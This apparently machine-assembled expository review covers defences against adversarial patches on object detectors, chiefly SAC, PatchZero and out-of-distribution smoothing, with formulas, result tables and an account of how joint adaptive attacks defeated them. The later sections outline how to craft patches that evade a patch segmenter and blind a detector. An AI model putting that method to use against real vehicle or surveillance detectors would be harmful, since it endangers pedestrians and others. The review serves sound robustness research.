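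*DisPatch* is closer to the ideal. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained only on clean images. The model regenerates the input to resemble them, and the defence replaces adversarial regions with the regenerated content.

Dividing the defence into two components makes failures easier to diagnose. If a pedestrian is missing from the output, either the oracle missed the patch or the smoother damaged the pedestrian, and the remedies differ. The division also lets a defender combine oracles by removing whatever any of them flags. This catches more patches but also produces more false alarms. If each of two oracles flags 1 per cent of natural pixels, together they flag between 1 and 2 per cent, depending on how much they overlap.

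### A four-pixel example

Take a row of four grey pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first two show a road and the other two belong to a patch. The oracle gives pixel i a score sᵢ, and the defender chooses a threshold τ = 0.5. The mask mᵢ is 1 if sᵢ is above τ and 0 otherwise. The smoother replaces flagged pixels with a fixed grey, r = 0.50:

outputᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) × inputᵢ + mᵢ × r

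This has the same form as the formula for pasting a patch into an image. The defender pastes a harmless patch over the attacker's.

| Pixel | Content | Input | Score | Mask | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2 | Road | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Patch | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Patch | 0.05 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.50 |

The patch is gone, but the defence hasn't recovered what was behind it. If the attacker lightens the fourth pixel from 0.05 to 0.20, its score drops from 0.81 to 0.49. Its mask value becomes 0, and the output for the row is 0.42, 0.45, 0.50, 0.20. Because a score just below the threshold gives no protection, the detector receives the attacker's pixel unchanged.

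One pixel that escapes the mask will rarely matter, but a patch has thousands of pixels, and the attack can still succeed if enough of them escape. *Segment and Complete* extends the mask to a complete shape, which can help because an unflagged pixel surrounded by flagged ones probably belongs to the same patch. This helps less if most of the patch stays below the threshold.

The defender could lower τ to 0.45, but the attacker could then aim for 0.44. The lower threshold would also remove any natural content with a score of 0.46, perhaps part of a brightly coloured shop sign. Choosing a threshold is hard even without an attacker. Zhao (2024) found in *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* that thresholding anomaly scores for unfamiliar objects can produce fragmented and inaccurate masks. For two of the existing methods, the comparison used the best threshold for each dataset, which a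 defender wouldn't know in advance.

### The three premises

As an argument, the case for out-of-distribution smoothing rests on three premises:

1. The oracle can distinguish patches from natural content.
2. The smoother can replace flagged content without losing real objects.
3. An attacker cannot satisfy the oracle and fool the detector with the same patch.

Xu and colleagues argue that patches can be distinguished from natural images because, despite their variety, they tend to be highly textured and look different. An effective patch that receives the same scores as ordinary content would be a counterexample. The obvious candidates are naturalistic patches, which attackers design to look like ordinary pictures or objects.

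A naturalistic patch that gets past one oracle may still be detectable by another. *NAPGuard* (Wu, 2024) describes a detector built specifically for such patches and reports a 60.24 per cent improvement in average precision at finding them. Zheng and colleagues tested defences on 94 types of patches and concluded that naturalistic ones are hard to stop because of their data distribution, rather than the high frequencies (fine detail) that researchers had commonly blamed. Using their benchmark's more varied patches improved the average precision of existing defences by 15.09 per cent. Some failures therefore seem to come from what the oracles had learned. Neither result rules out a patch that no oracle could distinguish from a normal picture.

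Replacing flagged content is safe only if the oracle rarely flags real objects. The simplest test is to run the defence on clean images and see whether the detector's mAP falls. *AntiStyler*, another patch defence, lists reduced performance on benign images as a common limitation of earlier defences. An unchanged mAP isn't enough, because the defence may still harm detection of a few kinds of object. Road signs and high-visibility vests, for example, are bright and sharply patterned so that people notice them, and a defence that removed them could still leave mAP high if they were rare in the test set.

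Researchers also need to check that the defence preserves real objects in attacked images, because clean images can't show what happens to objects near a patch. If the oracle's mask is too large, it may remove a pedestrian along with the patch beside them. An attacker might even design a pattern that makes the oracle flag the pedestrian, so that the defence hides the pedestrian from the detector.

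The premise about attackers is the most demanding because it concerns patches that nobody has made yet. An oracle might recognise every existing patch and still fail against one computed to avoid it. With the symbols used earlier, the attacker looks for a patch p that makes

h( f( A(p, x, t) ) )

wrong, where A pastes the patch into the image, f is the oracle and smoother together, and h is the detector. Not every pixel has to pass the oracle. The attacker can sacrifice half the patch if the other half does enough damage.

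If a single patch reliably does this, the premise is false for that defence. Saha and colleagues evaded their own patch-recognition network this way in 2019, and Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks also substantially bypass more recent defences.

Failed attacks are much weaker evidence, since a better attack might have succeeded. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests and suggest several ways to improve the attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that defences were relatively robust if they had complex or random components, or if they relied on properties that all patches share. Reliance on a shared property is more reassuring, because complexity and randomness can make a successful patch harder to find by optimisation even if many exist.

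A weaker version of the premise may be enough in practice. Even if some patches get past the oracle, evading it restricts the attacker's choice of colours and shapes, and the remaining patches may do less harm or work from fewer viewpoints. This is essentially the argument for adding rules one after another. A defence of this kind should be judged by how much damage the most harmful patch that gets past the oracle can do.

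Checking each premise separately also doesn't show that the defence works. Zheng and colleagues found that patch-detection accuracy is a poor guide to a defence's performance, and that average precision on the attacked object is much more consistent with it. An oracle could outline nearly all of a patch but miss the few pixels that matter, or outline it perfectly when nothing of the object is left to recover.

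### Unusual content and harmful content

The defender wants to know whether content is harmful, but an oracle measures how unusual it is, and harmful content doesn't have to be unusual. One of the patches that Thys and colleagues computed resembled a teddy bear, and attackers who make naturalistic patches aim for this kind of resemblance. Natural content can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the side of a bus could make a car's detector report a person who isn't there.

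Unusual content is often harmless, too. The square of random noise in Saha and colleagues' control test didn't affect detection, although such squares rarely occur in photographs. Some unusual patterns are helpful. *Angelic Patches for Improving Third Party Object Detector Performance* (Si, 2023) uses the attacker's technique in reverse, optimising patches that partly cover an object so that existing detectors recognise it better, for example in fog. A smoother that removed everything unusual would also remove these helpful patches.

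Out-of-distribution smoothing therefore relies on a correlation between adversarial patches and patterns that don't occur in photographs. Attackers have tended to produce such patterns when they choose pixels only for their effect on a detector. A defence that looks for these patterns gives attackers a reason to avoid them, which may weaken the correlation.

The scores can also be misleading because they may not measure how unusual an input is. *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* criticises two common kinds of score, both taken from a classifier trained on ordinary classes. One treats the classifier's uncertainty as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution, and the other uses the input's distance from the training data in the network's internal features. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if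 the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, even though it looks nothing like either animal. The criticism doesn't apply directly to a segmenter trained to recognise patches, but it does apply to an oracle built from the detector's own confidence or features.

### Other methods called smoothing

In ordinary image processing, smoothing means blurring. An OOD smoother can blur the regions it flags, paint over them, or generate new content for them.

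Randomized smoothing is a certified defence, used mostly for classifiers. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. A small change to the original image can alter the vote only slightly, so if one label has a clear majority, one can prove that no change below a certain size will overturn it. The size of a change is usually measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and the proof covers changes of at most a few times σ, the standard deviation of the noise.

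A patch is far outside this limit. Suppose it covers 32 × 32 pixels, each with three colour values, and changes every value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is then √(3,072 × 0.25) ≈ 27.7, while the proof for σ = 0.5 covers a distance of around 2. Out-of-distribution smoothing has no such limit on the size of the change, and a larger change may be easier to detect, but the defence comes with no proof.

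Median smoothing uses the noisy copies to compute a number, such as an OOD score, instead of a label. The system scores each copy and takes the median. A few extreme values barely move a median, so the attacker has to change the score on a large share of the copies. This makes the score more stable but leaves the image unchanged, so a defender who used median smoothing inside an OOD oracle would still need a smoother to remove the patch.

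Demasked Smoothing comes closer because it replaces parts of the image. Yatsura describes it in a doctoral thesis as the first certified defence against patches for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. It covers parts of the image and fills them in by inpainting, which reconstructs missing content from its surroundings. However, it chooses which parts to cover by a fixed plan, regardless of how unusual they look.

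### Repairing regions or rejecting images

Much of the research on out-of-distribution detection concerns whole inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a detector measures how far an input is from known samples and filters it out if the distance is too large. This makes sense for a system that can decline to answer, such as a medical classifier that could refer an unfamiliar scan to a doctor.

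A single score for the whole image can easily miss a small patch. If natural pixels have an average score of 0.20 and patch pixels 0.90, adding a patch that covers 0.6 per cent of the image raises the average only to 0.204, well within the expected variation between ordinary photographs. Using the highest score in the image would solve this problem but would also reject any photograph with one odd detail.

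Rejection also creates a problem for a moving car, which needs pedestrian locations in every frame. An attacker who can't hide a pedestrian could still blind the system by triggering rejections, much as they could trigger DetectorGuard's alerts. Repairing the image keeps the detector running and preserves its detections in the rest of the scene. But a mistaken repair gives no warning, whereas a rejection at least shows that the system has no reliable answer. A sensible compromise might be to repair small regions and raise an alert when the mask covers a large part of the image.

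Zhao uses region scores to find unfamiliar objects, because a vehicle must detect anything on the road that its training didn't include. An out-of-distribution smoother would delete those same objects if its oracle flagged everything unusual, so an animal rarely seen in traffic could disappear from the image as the car approaches it. The defence therefore needs an oracle that flags patches but not other unfamiliar things, which is a reason to train it on examples of patches.

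## Patch segmenters trained on examples of patches

Liu and colleagues trained the patch segmenter in *Segment and Complete* (SAC) on photographs with tens of thousands of computed patches pasted into them. Xu and colleagues took a similar approach in *PatchZero*. Both defences did well against attacks their own researchers designed, but an attack in *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* later defeated both.

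### How SAC trains its segmenter

SAC's segmenter is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to capture its overall content and then enlarges it to label individual pixels. It estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and SAC flags the pixels whose probability is above 0.5.

For each dataset, Liu and colleagues generated 55,000 attacked images, each with a 100 × 100 pixel patch that damaged the detector's output. They trained the segmenter to minimise binary cross-entropy, which penalises each pixel by the negative logarithm of the probability the segmenter gave the correct label. The loss for a patch pixel is 0.11 if the segmenter gives it a 0.9 probability of belonging to a patch, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. During training, they replaced 30 per cent of the attacked images with clean versions so that the segmenter would also work well on ordinary photographs.

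To prepare the segmenter for patches computed to evade it, Liu and colleagues added a stage called self adversarial training, with the objective

minimise over θ: λ · E[ B( s(x), 0 ) ] + (1 − λ) · E[ max over p: B( s( A(p, x, t) ), M ) ]

Here s is the segmenter, θ its weights, B the cross-entropy and 0 the empty mask that a clean image should receive. As before, A(p, x, t) is the patched image, now with the patch at a random position, and M is the patch's mask. The clean images have a weight of λ = 0.3. The objective has the same form as the one for adversarial training of a detector, but the attack targets the segmenter's mask.

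This objective leaves out the detector, which saves a lot of computation because the segmenter is much smaller. One pass over the COCO training images took about eight hours on ten GPUs, compared with 32 hours for one pass of adversarial training on the detector itself. The same segmenter can also protect several detectors. However, a patch that fools the segmenter won't necessarily fool the detector, so some of the training may be on patches that no attacker would use.

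### The shape-completion guarantee

The segmenter can miss part of a patch, especially under attack. Shape completion fills the gaps by assuming that the patch is a square. It compares masks by Hamming distance, the number of pixels where they differ, so missed patch pixels and false alarms count equally.

Let M̂ be the segmenter's mask and M the true mask of a patch measuring s × s pixels. The guarantee is that if

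d(M̂, M) / s² ≤ γ

then the completed mask covers the whole patch. To achieve this, SAC checks every s × s square in the image and covers all those whose distance from M̂ is within the limit γ. If the true patch is within the limit, it must be one of these squares.

Take a 4 × 4 patch in rows 1 to 4 and columns 1 to 4 of a larger image. Suppose the segmenter misses three pixels in the patch's left column and wrongly flags one pixel to its right:

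| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | missed | flagged | flagged | flagged | false alarm |
| Row 2 | missed | flagged | flagged | flagged | – |
| Row 3 | missed | flagged | flagged | flagged | – |
| Row 4 | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | – |

The segmenter's mask differs from the true one in four pixels, so the relative distance is 4/16 = 0.25. With γ = 0.25, the true square qualifies. The square one column to the right qualifies too, because it also differs from the segmenter's mask in four pixels, with three unflagged pixels inside it and one flagged pixel outside. SAC has no way to identify the real patch, so it covers both squares. The completed mask has 20 pixels, 16 from the patch and four from the background.

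If the segmenter flags nothing, all 16 patch pixels are wrong and the relative distance is 1. If γ were also 1, every square in the image would qualify and SAC would black out even a clean photograph, so Liu and colleagues keep γ below 1. The guarantee therefore never applies to a patch that the segmenter misses completely. It also doesn't limit how far an attacker can push the segmenter's mask from the true one. Unlike DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, SAC offers no proof that a given attack will fail.

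In practice, the patch's size is unknown, so SAC tries several, from 25 to 125 pixels on COCO. It starts with γ = 0.1 and, if no square qualifies, tries 0.37, 0.56 and so on up to 0.994. The search stops as soon as it finds a square, which weakens the guarantee. If the segmenter marks only a 50 × 50 corner of a 100 × 100 patch, that corner perfectly matches a 50 × 50 square, so the search stops at γ = 0.1 and leaves most of the patch in the image. For patches whose size is on the list, full coverage is therefore certain only up to a relative distance of 0.1.

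Adaptive attacks often seem to have exceeded this limit. Liu and colleagues tested different search settings against 100 × 100 patches on 200 validation images from xView, a dataset of overhead photographs. With the same spacing between thresholds, mAP was 12.5 when the search ended at γ = 0.41 and 16.2 when it continued to 0.79. The extra range could help only on images where no square lay within 0.41 of the segmenter's mask, so the segmenter must have made large errors on many images. Shape completion was still useful in those cases, but it was more a reasonable guess than a guarantee.

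The distance formula also causes a problem when there are two patches. If the segmenter flags F pixels in the whole image and I of them lie inside a candidate square, the relative distance is

1 + (F − 2I) / s²

This is below 1 only if the square contains more than half of all flagged pixels. If two equally large patches are far apart, no square can contain more than half, so shape completion returns nothing even if the segmenter outlines both patches perfectly. SAC could still remove the pixels the segmenter flagged, since Liu and colleagues combine the two masks when they don't know the patch's shape. Their tests used one patch per image.

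After completing the mask, SAC sets every pixel under it to black and passes the image to the detector.

### SAC's results on COCO and xView

Liu and colleagues tested SAC with Faster R-CNN on 1,000 images from each dataset. For each image, they computed a separate patch in 200 steps, placed it at random and allowed its pixels to take any colour. This attacker is stronger than one who has to print a single patch for many scenes, because the patch can be tailored to a known image and position.

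The ordinary attack targeted only the detector, while the adaptive one targeted the whole pipeline. A threshold blocks gradients because a slight change in a pixel's patch probability usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the researchers used a straight-through estimator. This applies the threshold when computing the output but treats it as if it left its input unchanged when computing the gradient. The table gives mAP for 100 × 100 patches. Local gradient smoothing is an earlier defence that suppresses regions with strong contrast between neighbouring pixels.

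| Defence | COCO, clean | COCO, ordinary attack | COCO, adaptive attack | xView, clean | xView, ordinary attack | xView, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 21.8 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
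| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

These were very good results for 2022. SAC recovered 88 per cent of the mAP that the ordinary attack removed on COCO, without any loss on clean images, and the adaptive attack barely changed this. Results for other patch sizes were similar, although SAC's mAP under adaptive attack fell to 39.2 on COCO for patches of 125 × 125 pixels. The comparison with adversarial training is less conclusive. Liu and colleagues concede that adversarial training might have done better with longer training or better settings, but they lacked the computing resources to try.

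They also removed parts of SAC to see what each contributed. These figures are again for adaptive attacks with 100 × 100 patches:

| Version | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on fixed patches | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| The same, plus self adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| The same, plus shape completion | 44.0 | 22.1 |

A segmenter trained on 50,000 patches was almost useless on COCO against an attacker who took it into account. Self adversarial training produced most of the improvement on COCO, while shape completion contributed more on xView. The good results on COCO therefore depend mainly on how well the segmenter resists new attacks, which only stronger attacks can test.

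SAC also worked against some kinds of patch it had not been trained on. DPatch, the 2018 attack, lowered mAP on COCO to 29.1 without a defence and to 44.1 with SAC. SAC remained effective against circular, rectangular and elliptical patches, although it sometimes masked more than the patch because it was fitting squares to it. On xView, SAC became less effective when the attacker changed colours by smaller amounts, since the patches were harder to see, but the detector still performed better with SAC than without it. The same segmenter also protected another detector, SSD, without retraining. A momentum-based attack lowered SSD's mAP from about 44 on clean images to 10.4 without a defence and 38.5 with SAC.

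Liu and colleagues describe three ways SAC failed. Very rarely, it missed the patch entirely. More often, it removed the patch, but the detector mistook the black square left in its place for an object such as a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. Training the detector on images with random black squares might prevent this. SAC also couldn't recover an object that the patch had covered.

### A test on photographs of printed patches

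In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) released 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Twenty volunteers took the pictures with their phones in public places, choosing their own distances and angles. The patches were about 25 centimetres across and typically filled 2 per cent of the image. Each was a hallucination attack designed to make one of three detectors report a particular object, such as an apple or a person.

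A targeted attack counts as successful if the detector reports the intended object with a confidence above 0.30 and its box overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. Even by this lenient standard, the targeted success rate on Faster R-CNN across all 60 patches was only 24 per cent for digital patches and 11 per cent for printed ones. The digital patches were larger in the image, so printing may not account for the whole difference. False detections of any class at the patch were more common, at 77 per cent for digital patches and 38 per cent for printed ones.

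APRICOT came with boxes around the patches but no pixel masks, so Liu and colleagues drew the masks by hand and released them as APRICOT-Mask. They trained a larger U-Net on photographs of 54 patches and tested SAC on 138 photographs of the other six. The detector was a version of Faster R-CNN that had not been used to compute the patches.

SAC lowered the targeted success rate from 7.97 to 2.17 per cent, or from 11 of the 138 photographs without a defence to three. The attack succeeded in seven photographs with local gradient smoothing, ten with spatial smoothing, 11 with JPEG compression and 12 with adversarial training. SAC did best, but the difference from no defence is only eight photographs, and several photographs show the same patch. Because the attack rarely succeeded even without a defence, the test is only weak evidence of how SAC would handle an effective printed attack.

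The attackers also didn't know about SAC, because they made the patches three years earlier. The test measured only whether SAC removed the false detection each patch was meant to cause. It didn't count false detections of other classes, and it couldn't measure whether the detector still found the real objects in the scene after SAC was applied, because APRICOT doesn't label them.

An experiment by Braunegg and colleagues shows more about what a network learns from examples of patches. They trained a Faster R-CNN to find patches on COCO images with digital patches pasted in, then tested it on APRICOT photographs. Its average precision was 94.3 at an IoU of 0.5. A second network, whose training patches were all random noise, scored 93.6. Both networks were also trained to detect ordinary objects, and without that training the scores were 73.9 and 47.8.

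The two higher scores are close, which suggests that a network can find patches without recognising anything that makes them adversarial. Braunegg and colleagues concluded that shape, colour and strong texture were enough to identify the patches, and the networks' most confident false alarms were mostly colourful, highly textured objects. This supports the premise that an oracle can distinguish patches from natural content, at least for patches that look like these. But they warned in 2019 that attackers could probably evade such a network by optimising patches against it or by giving patches the colours and textures of natural scenes.

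### PatchZero

PatchZero identifies patch pixels with PSPNet, a segmentation network that combines information from regions of several sizes. PatchZero makes no assumption about a patch's shape, and its only correction to the resulting mask is to dilate it by a few pixels, because the network tends to miss pixels along the patch's border. It then fills the masked area with the mean colour of the dataset.

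Xu and colleagues trained the segmenter on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, in two stages. In stage one, the patches targeted only the detector. In stage two, they computed new patches against the whole pipeline at every training step, using the segmenter's current weights. They didn't start with these adaptive patches because an untrained segmenter produces more or less random gradients, which would steer the attack in the wrong direction.

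The adaptive attack used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a general technique for attacking systems that contain steps that block gradients. The attacker runs the real step to compute the output and substitutes a similar, smooth function to compute the gradient. SAC's straight-through estimator is a simple case, in which the substitute returns its input unchanged. Xu and colleagues used a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that resembles a threshold more closely than SAC's substitute does.

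They tested PatchZero on Pascal VOC with Faster R-CNN, using randomly placed patches of 120 × 120 pixels. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A perfect mask marks exactly the patch's pixels, so its result shows what this kind of repair could achieve if the segmenter made no errors.

| Defence | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 10.9 |
| Perfect mask | 76.4 | 68.8 |
| JPEG compression | 75.0 | 48.1 |
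| Adversarial training | 75.1 | 31.9 |
| PatchZero, ordinary attack | 75.3 | 66.1 |
| PatchZero, adaptive attack | 75.3 | 60.0 |

The difference between 76.4 and 68.8 comes from covering part of the scene, which no segmenter could avoid. PatchZero came within three points of the perfect mask under the ordinary attack and within nine under the adaptive one. JPEG compression and adversarial training were tested only against the ordinary attack, so the table probably overstates how well they work.

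However, the attack was weaker than the one on SAC. Xu and colleagues used a perturbation strength of 0.3 for the VOC test, where 1 would have allowed any colour. Each step changed a colour value by 0.1, ten times as much as in SAC's tests, so the attack could make only coarse adjustments within a narrow range. This limit may also make patches harder for PatchZero to find, as it did for SAC, so it doesn't necessarily favour the defence. But printed patches have no such limit, and 60.0 mAP may overstate PatchZero's robustness to them.

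Xu and colleagues measured the segmenter's accuracy on RESISC-45, a dataset of aerial images for classification. Under an ordinary attack, the segmenter found 99.8 per cent of patch pixels and the classifier's accuracy was 85.0 per cent. Under the adaptive attack, the segmenter found 98.8 per cent, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent. They observed that the missed pixels, especially those along the border, could affect the result.

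PatchZero handled new shapes fairly well. After training only on squares, it kept a detector's mAP at 20.7 against the diamonds, octagons and rectangles in Dynamic APRICOT, a later dataset. Without a defence, the attack reduced mAP from 27.3 to zero. PatchZero's performance on new kinds of attack depended more on the training examples. In a test with ImageNet classifiers, accuracy under a subtle attack was 67.0 per cent with a segmenter trained on another attack's strongly coloured patches, and 77.4 per cent with one trained on the subtler patches. The segmenter trained on subtler patches also worked almost as well as the others against the strongly coloured ones. This suggests that defenders should train on the least conspicuous patches they can make.

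Xu and colleagues also show a case in which PatchZero missed a patch because its texture was similar to the background, a weakness that Braunegg and colleagues expected attackers to exploit.

### What the researchers' own attacks targeted

Both defences rely on future patches resembling the ones they were trained on. SAC also requires, at least for its guarantee, that the patch be a single square of a listed size. This restriction helps when the segmenter finds only part of a square patch, and PatchZero's only comparable step is dilation. But PatchZero doesn't depend on a fixed list of sizes or on a distance rule that fails with two equal patches.

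SAC and PatchZero also train their segmenters on different attacks. SAC uses patches designed to fool only the segmenter, which covers a wide range of patterns but ignores their effect on the detector. PatchZero uses patches that damage the detector's output after passing through the defence, so its examples are closer to what an attacker would use. However, Xu and colleagues evaluated PatchZero with the same kind of adaptive attack they had used in training, and a different attack might have found weaknesses that this one didn't.

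Xu and colleagues believe that SAC's straight-through estimator gives a weaker attack than their sigmoid, which would make SAC's results look too good. They couldn't test this, because SAC's code wasn't available and the two papers used different datasets. Liu and colleagues tried making their attack more elaborate in two ways. One version also estimated gradients for the search over γ, and the other used a smooth approximation to the rule for combining squares. Neither was substantially better than the simple version under any setting, and both were usually worse. This makes it less likely that a small improvement to the gradients would have defeated SAC, but all three versions had the same goal.

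The attack aimed to increase the detector's loss after the defence had processed the image. This objective provides little useful gradient once the segmenter has found the patch, because the defence replaces the masked pixels and changing them no longer affects the detector directly. The only remaining gradient passes through the mask and depends on how the attacker approximates the threshold. An attack that starts with a fully masked patch may therefore make little progress, even if patches that evade the segmenter exist.

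The attacker could instead add a second term to the objective that directly rewards low patch probabilities. The segmenter computes these probabilities before it applies the threshold, so their gradients are available even when the mask covers the whole patch. Self adversarial training uses a similar objective without the detector's loss. Neither paper reports an adaptive attack that combines low patch probabilities with the detector's loss in one objective.

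The tests also left out printed patches computed to evade the defence and patches designed to look natural. SAC's digital tests covered three attack methods and two detectors, compared with 13 attacks and 11 detectors in the 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

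## Attacks aimed at the patch finder and the detector together

To beat SAC or PatchZero, an attacker has to get enough of a patch past the segmenter and then fool the detector with what gets through. The adaptive attacks in the original papers used only the detector's loss on the repaired image to pursue both aims. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Feng and colleagues targeted the segmenter and the detector at the same time. This worked better than attacking the pipeline end to end, and it defeated both defences.

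### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Researchers normally test a defence against attackers who know how it works, because a defence is hard to keep secret. Someone who wants to fool a car's detector can buy the car and study its software. Knowing the defence can help an attacker a lot. The blur that Saha and colleagues tested, for example, helped only against an attacker who didn't expect it.

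Even a well-informed attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described a common reason, obfuscated gradients, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence obfuscates gradients if it makes them zero, random or misleading while inputs that fool the model still exist. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls, although a larger change could still fool the model.

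"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

Researchers responded by including adaptive attacks in their papers, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented 13 published defences whose creators had tried to evaluate them this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), they concluded that this testing can't be automated because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defence.

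Patch defences have a similar record. Fu (2025) writes in *DiffPAD* that earlier methods for cleaning patched images fail against adaptive attacks that avoid gradient obfuscation. Mangaokar (2025), who co-wrote the December 2024 paper, also lists adversarial training among the approaches that have failed against adaptive adversaries, in *Evaluating and Designing Defenses against Input Perturbation Attacks on Black-Box Machine-Learning Models*. That claim seems too sweeping for patches, since adversarial training with PBCAT doubled a detector's average precision against attackers who knew the defended model.

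### How a mask blocks the gradient

The same 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA, the technique used in PatchZero's adaptive attack. In many simple cases, the smooth substitute for the blocking step is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

The identity works well for JPEG compression because the compressed image looks much like the original. But a masked patch looks nothing like the original patch, so using the identity for the whole defence would mislead the attacker into adjusting the patch's pixels as if they still reached the detector. Feng and colleagues noted in 2022 that it was still an open question how to evaluate more complex preprocessing properly.

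The difficulty is visible in the smoother's formula. For one pixel with value p, mask value m and replacement grey r, the output is (1 − m) × p + m × r. A small change in p changes the output at a rate of

(1 − m) + (r − p) × ∂m/∂p

The first term is the pixel's direct effect on the detector through its own colour, and the second is its effect through the mask. In a real segmenter, a pixel also affects its neighbours' scores, which the formula leaves out. Once the oracle flags the pixel, m is 1 and the first term is zero. A hard threshold also makes ∂m/∂p zero, except exactly at the threshold, so the second term is zero too.

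In the earlier four-pixel example, the fourth pixel had a value of 0.05 and a score of 0.81, so the smoother replaced it with a grey of 0.50. If the attacker lightens it to 0.06, the score might fall to 0.79. That is still above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector again receives 0.50 and its loss doesn't change. The attacker therefore can't tell from the loss that lightening the pixel further would help, even though a value of 0.20 would have escaped the mask.

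BPDA restores the second term by replacing the threshold with a smoother function, as the SAC and PatchZero researchers did. But the resulting gradient only measures whether the detector's loss would rise if a little of a pixel's colour showed through the grey. A patch works as a pattern, so exposing one of its pixels may do nothing or even help the detector.

The third pixel is white. If brightening that position would slightly lower the detector's loss, the gradient pushes the attack towards keeping the pixel masked. A complete pattern of black and white shapes might still hide a pedestrian, but an attack that follows this gradient may never produce one. It can keep producing patches that the segmenter masks completely, which makes the defence look robust.

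An experiment by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Their end-to-end attack worked well against a segmenter trained only on fixed patches, so the gradient was clearly useful there, but it did much less damage after self adversarial training. Either few harmful patches could now evade the segmenter, or the segmenter masked the attacker's early attempts so thoroughly that the gradient was no longer useful. An end-to-end attack alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

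### Adding the oracle's score to the objective

A joint attack gives the attacker a separate reason to lower the oracle's scores. Its general form is

maximise over p: E[ J( h(x'), y ) − w · O(x') ]

where p is now the whole patch and x' = A(p, x, t) is the patched image before any repair. As before, h is the detector, J its loss and y the true boxes and labels. O is the average score that the oracle gives the patch's pixels, and w is a weight that sets how much this matters compared with the damage to the detector. The formula illustrates the idea, and the exact loss that Feng and colleagues used may differ.

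The first term favours patches that would fool the detector if there were no defence, and the second favours patches that the oracle rates as ordinary. Neither term depends on the smoother, so both can provide a gradient even when the mask covers the entire patch. In the four-pixel example, the drop in score from 0.81 to 0.79 now counts as progress, so the attack keeps lightening the pixel. Once enough pixels score below the threshold, the smoother leaves them unchanged and they affect the detector.

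Evading the patch finder can conflict with fooling the detector. A plain grey square would get a low score from the patch finder but do little harm, while a patch computed only to fool the detector would do a lot of harm if it weren't masked. The weight in the attack's objective sets the balance between the two aims, and a poor choice can make the attack fail even if a successful patch exists. An attacker needs only one weight that works, so a defender who tries a few and sees no damage has little evidence that the defence is secure. Both have to test the finished patch on the real pipeline, including its threshold, because the objective only approximates what the attacker wants.

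Neither SAC's nor PatchZero's segmenter was trained on patches optimised with one loss term for evading the segmenter and another for fooling the detector. Adding such patches to the training data would be an obvious next step, but it might only lead to new attacks.

### What happened to SAC and PatchZero

Feng and colleagues used patches of 100 × 100 pixels against both defences:

| Defence | Dataset | Starting mAP | mAP under the joint attack |
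|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | COCO | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| PatchZero | Pascal VOC | 68.9 | 7.0 |

Each system lost almost nine tenths of its starting score. It is unclear, even from the original papers, whether the starting scores are clean mAP or mAP under a weaker attack. SAC originally scored 49.0 on clean COCO images and 45.0 under the ordinary attack. Both are below its starting score of 53.6, so the newer test must have used a different setup. PatchZero's starting score of 68.9 lies between the 75.3 that Xu and colleagues measured on clean images and the 66.1 they measured under an ordinary attack.

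If the starting figures were measured on clean images, any patch would cause part of the drop by covering some of the scene. If they were measured under an earlier attack, the whole drop is additional damage from the joint attack.

The final scores are very low under either reading. In the original tests, detectors with no defence scored 14.4 on COCO and 10.9 on VOC. The setups differ, so this doesn't show that the defences made the detectors worse, but there is little sign that the defences protected them. The much higher scores in the original adaptive tests, 44.0 for SAC and 60.0 for PatchZero, therefore seem to be due in large part to weak attacks.

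The result also suggests that the choice of objective matters more than how the threshold is approximated, which was the subject of the earlier debate. The SAC and PatchZero papers both refined the gradient of the same objective. Changing the objective made a much larger difference than Liu and colleagues had found from changing the approximation.

### What this means for the third premise

The third premise, that no patch can both get past the oracle and fool the detector, is false for SAC and PatchZero under white-box attack. The weaker version, that patches that get past the oracle might do less harm, also fails. Whatever limits the segmenters placed on a patch's colours and shapes, attackers could still disable the detector almost completely.

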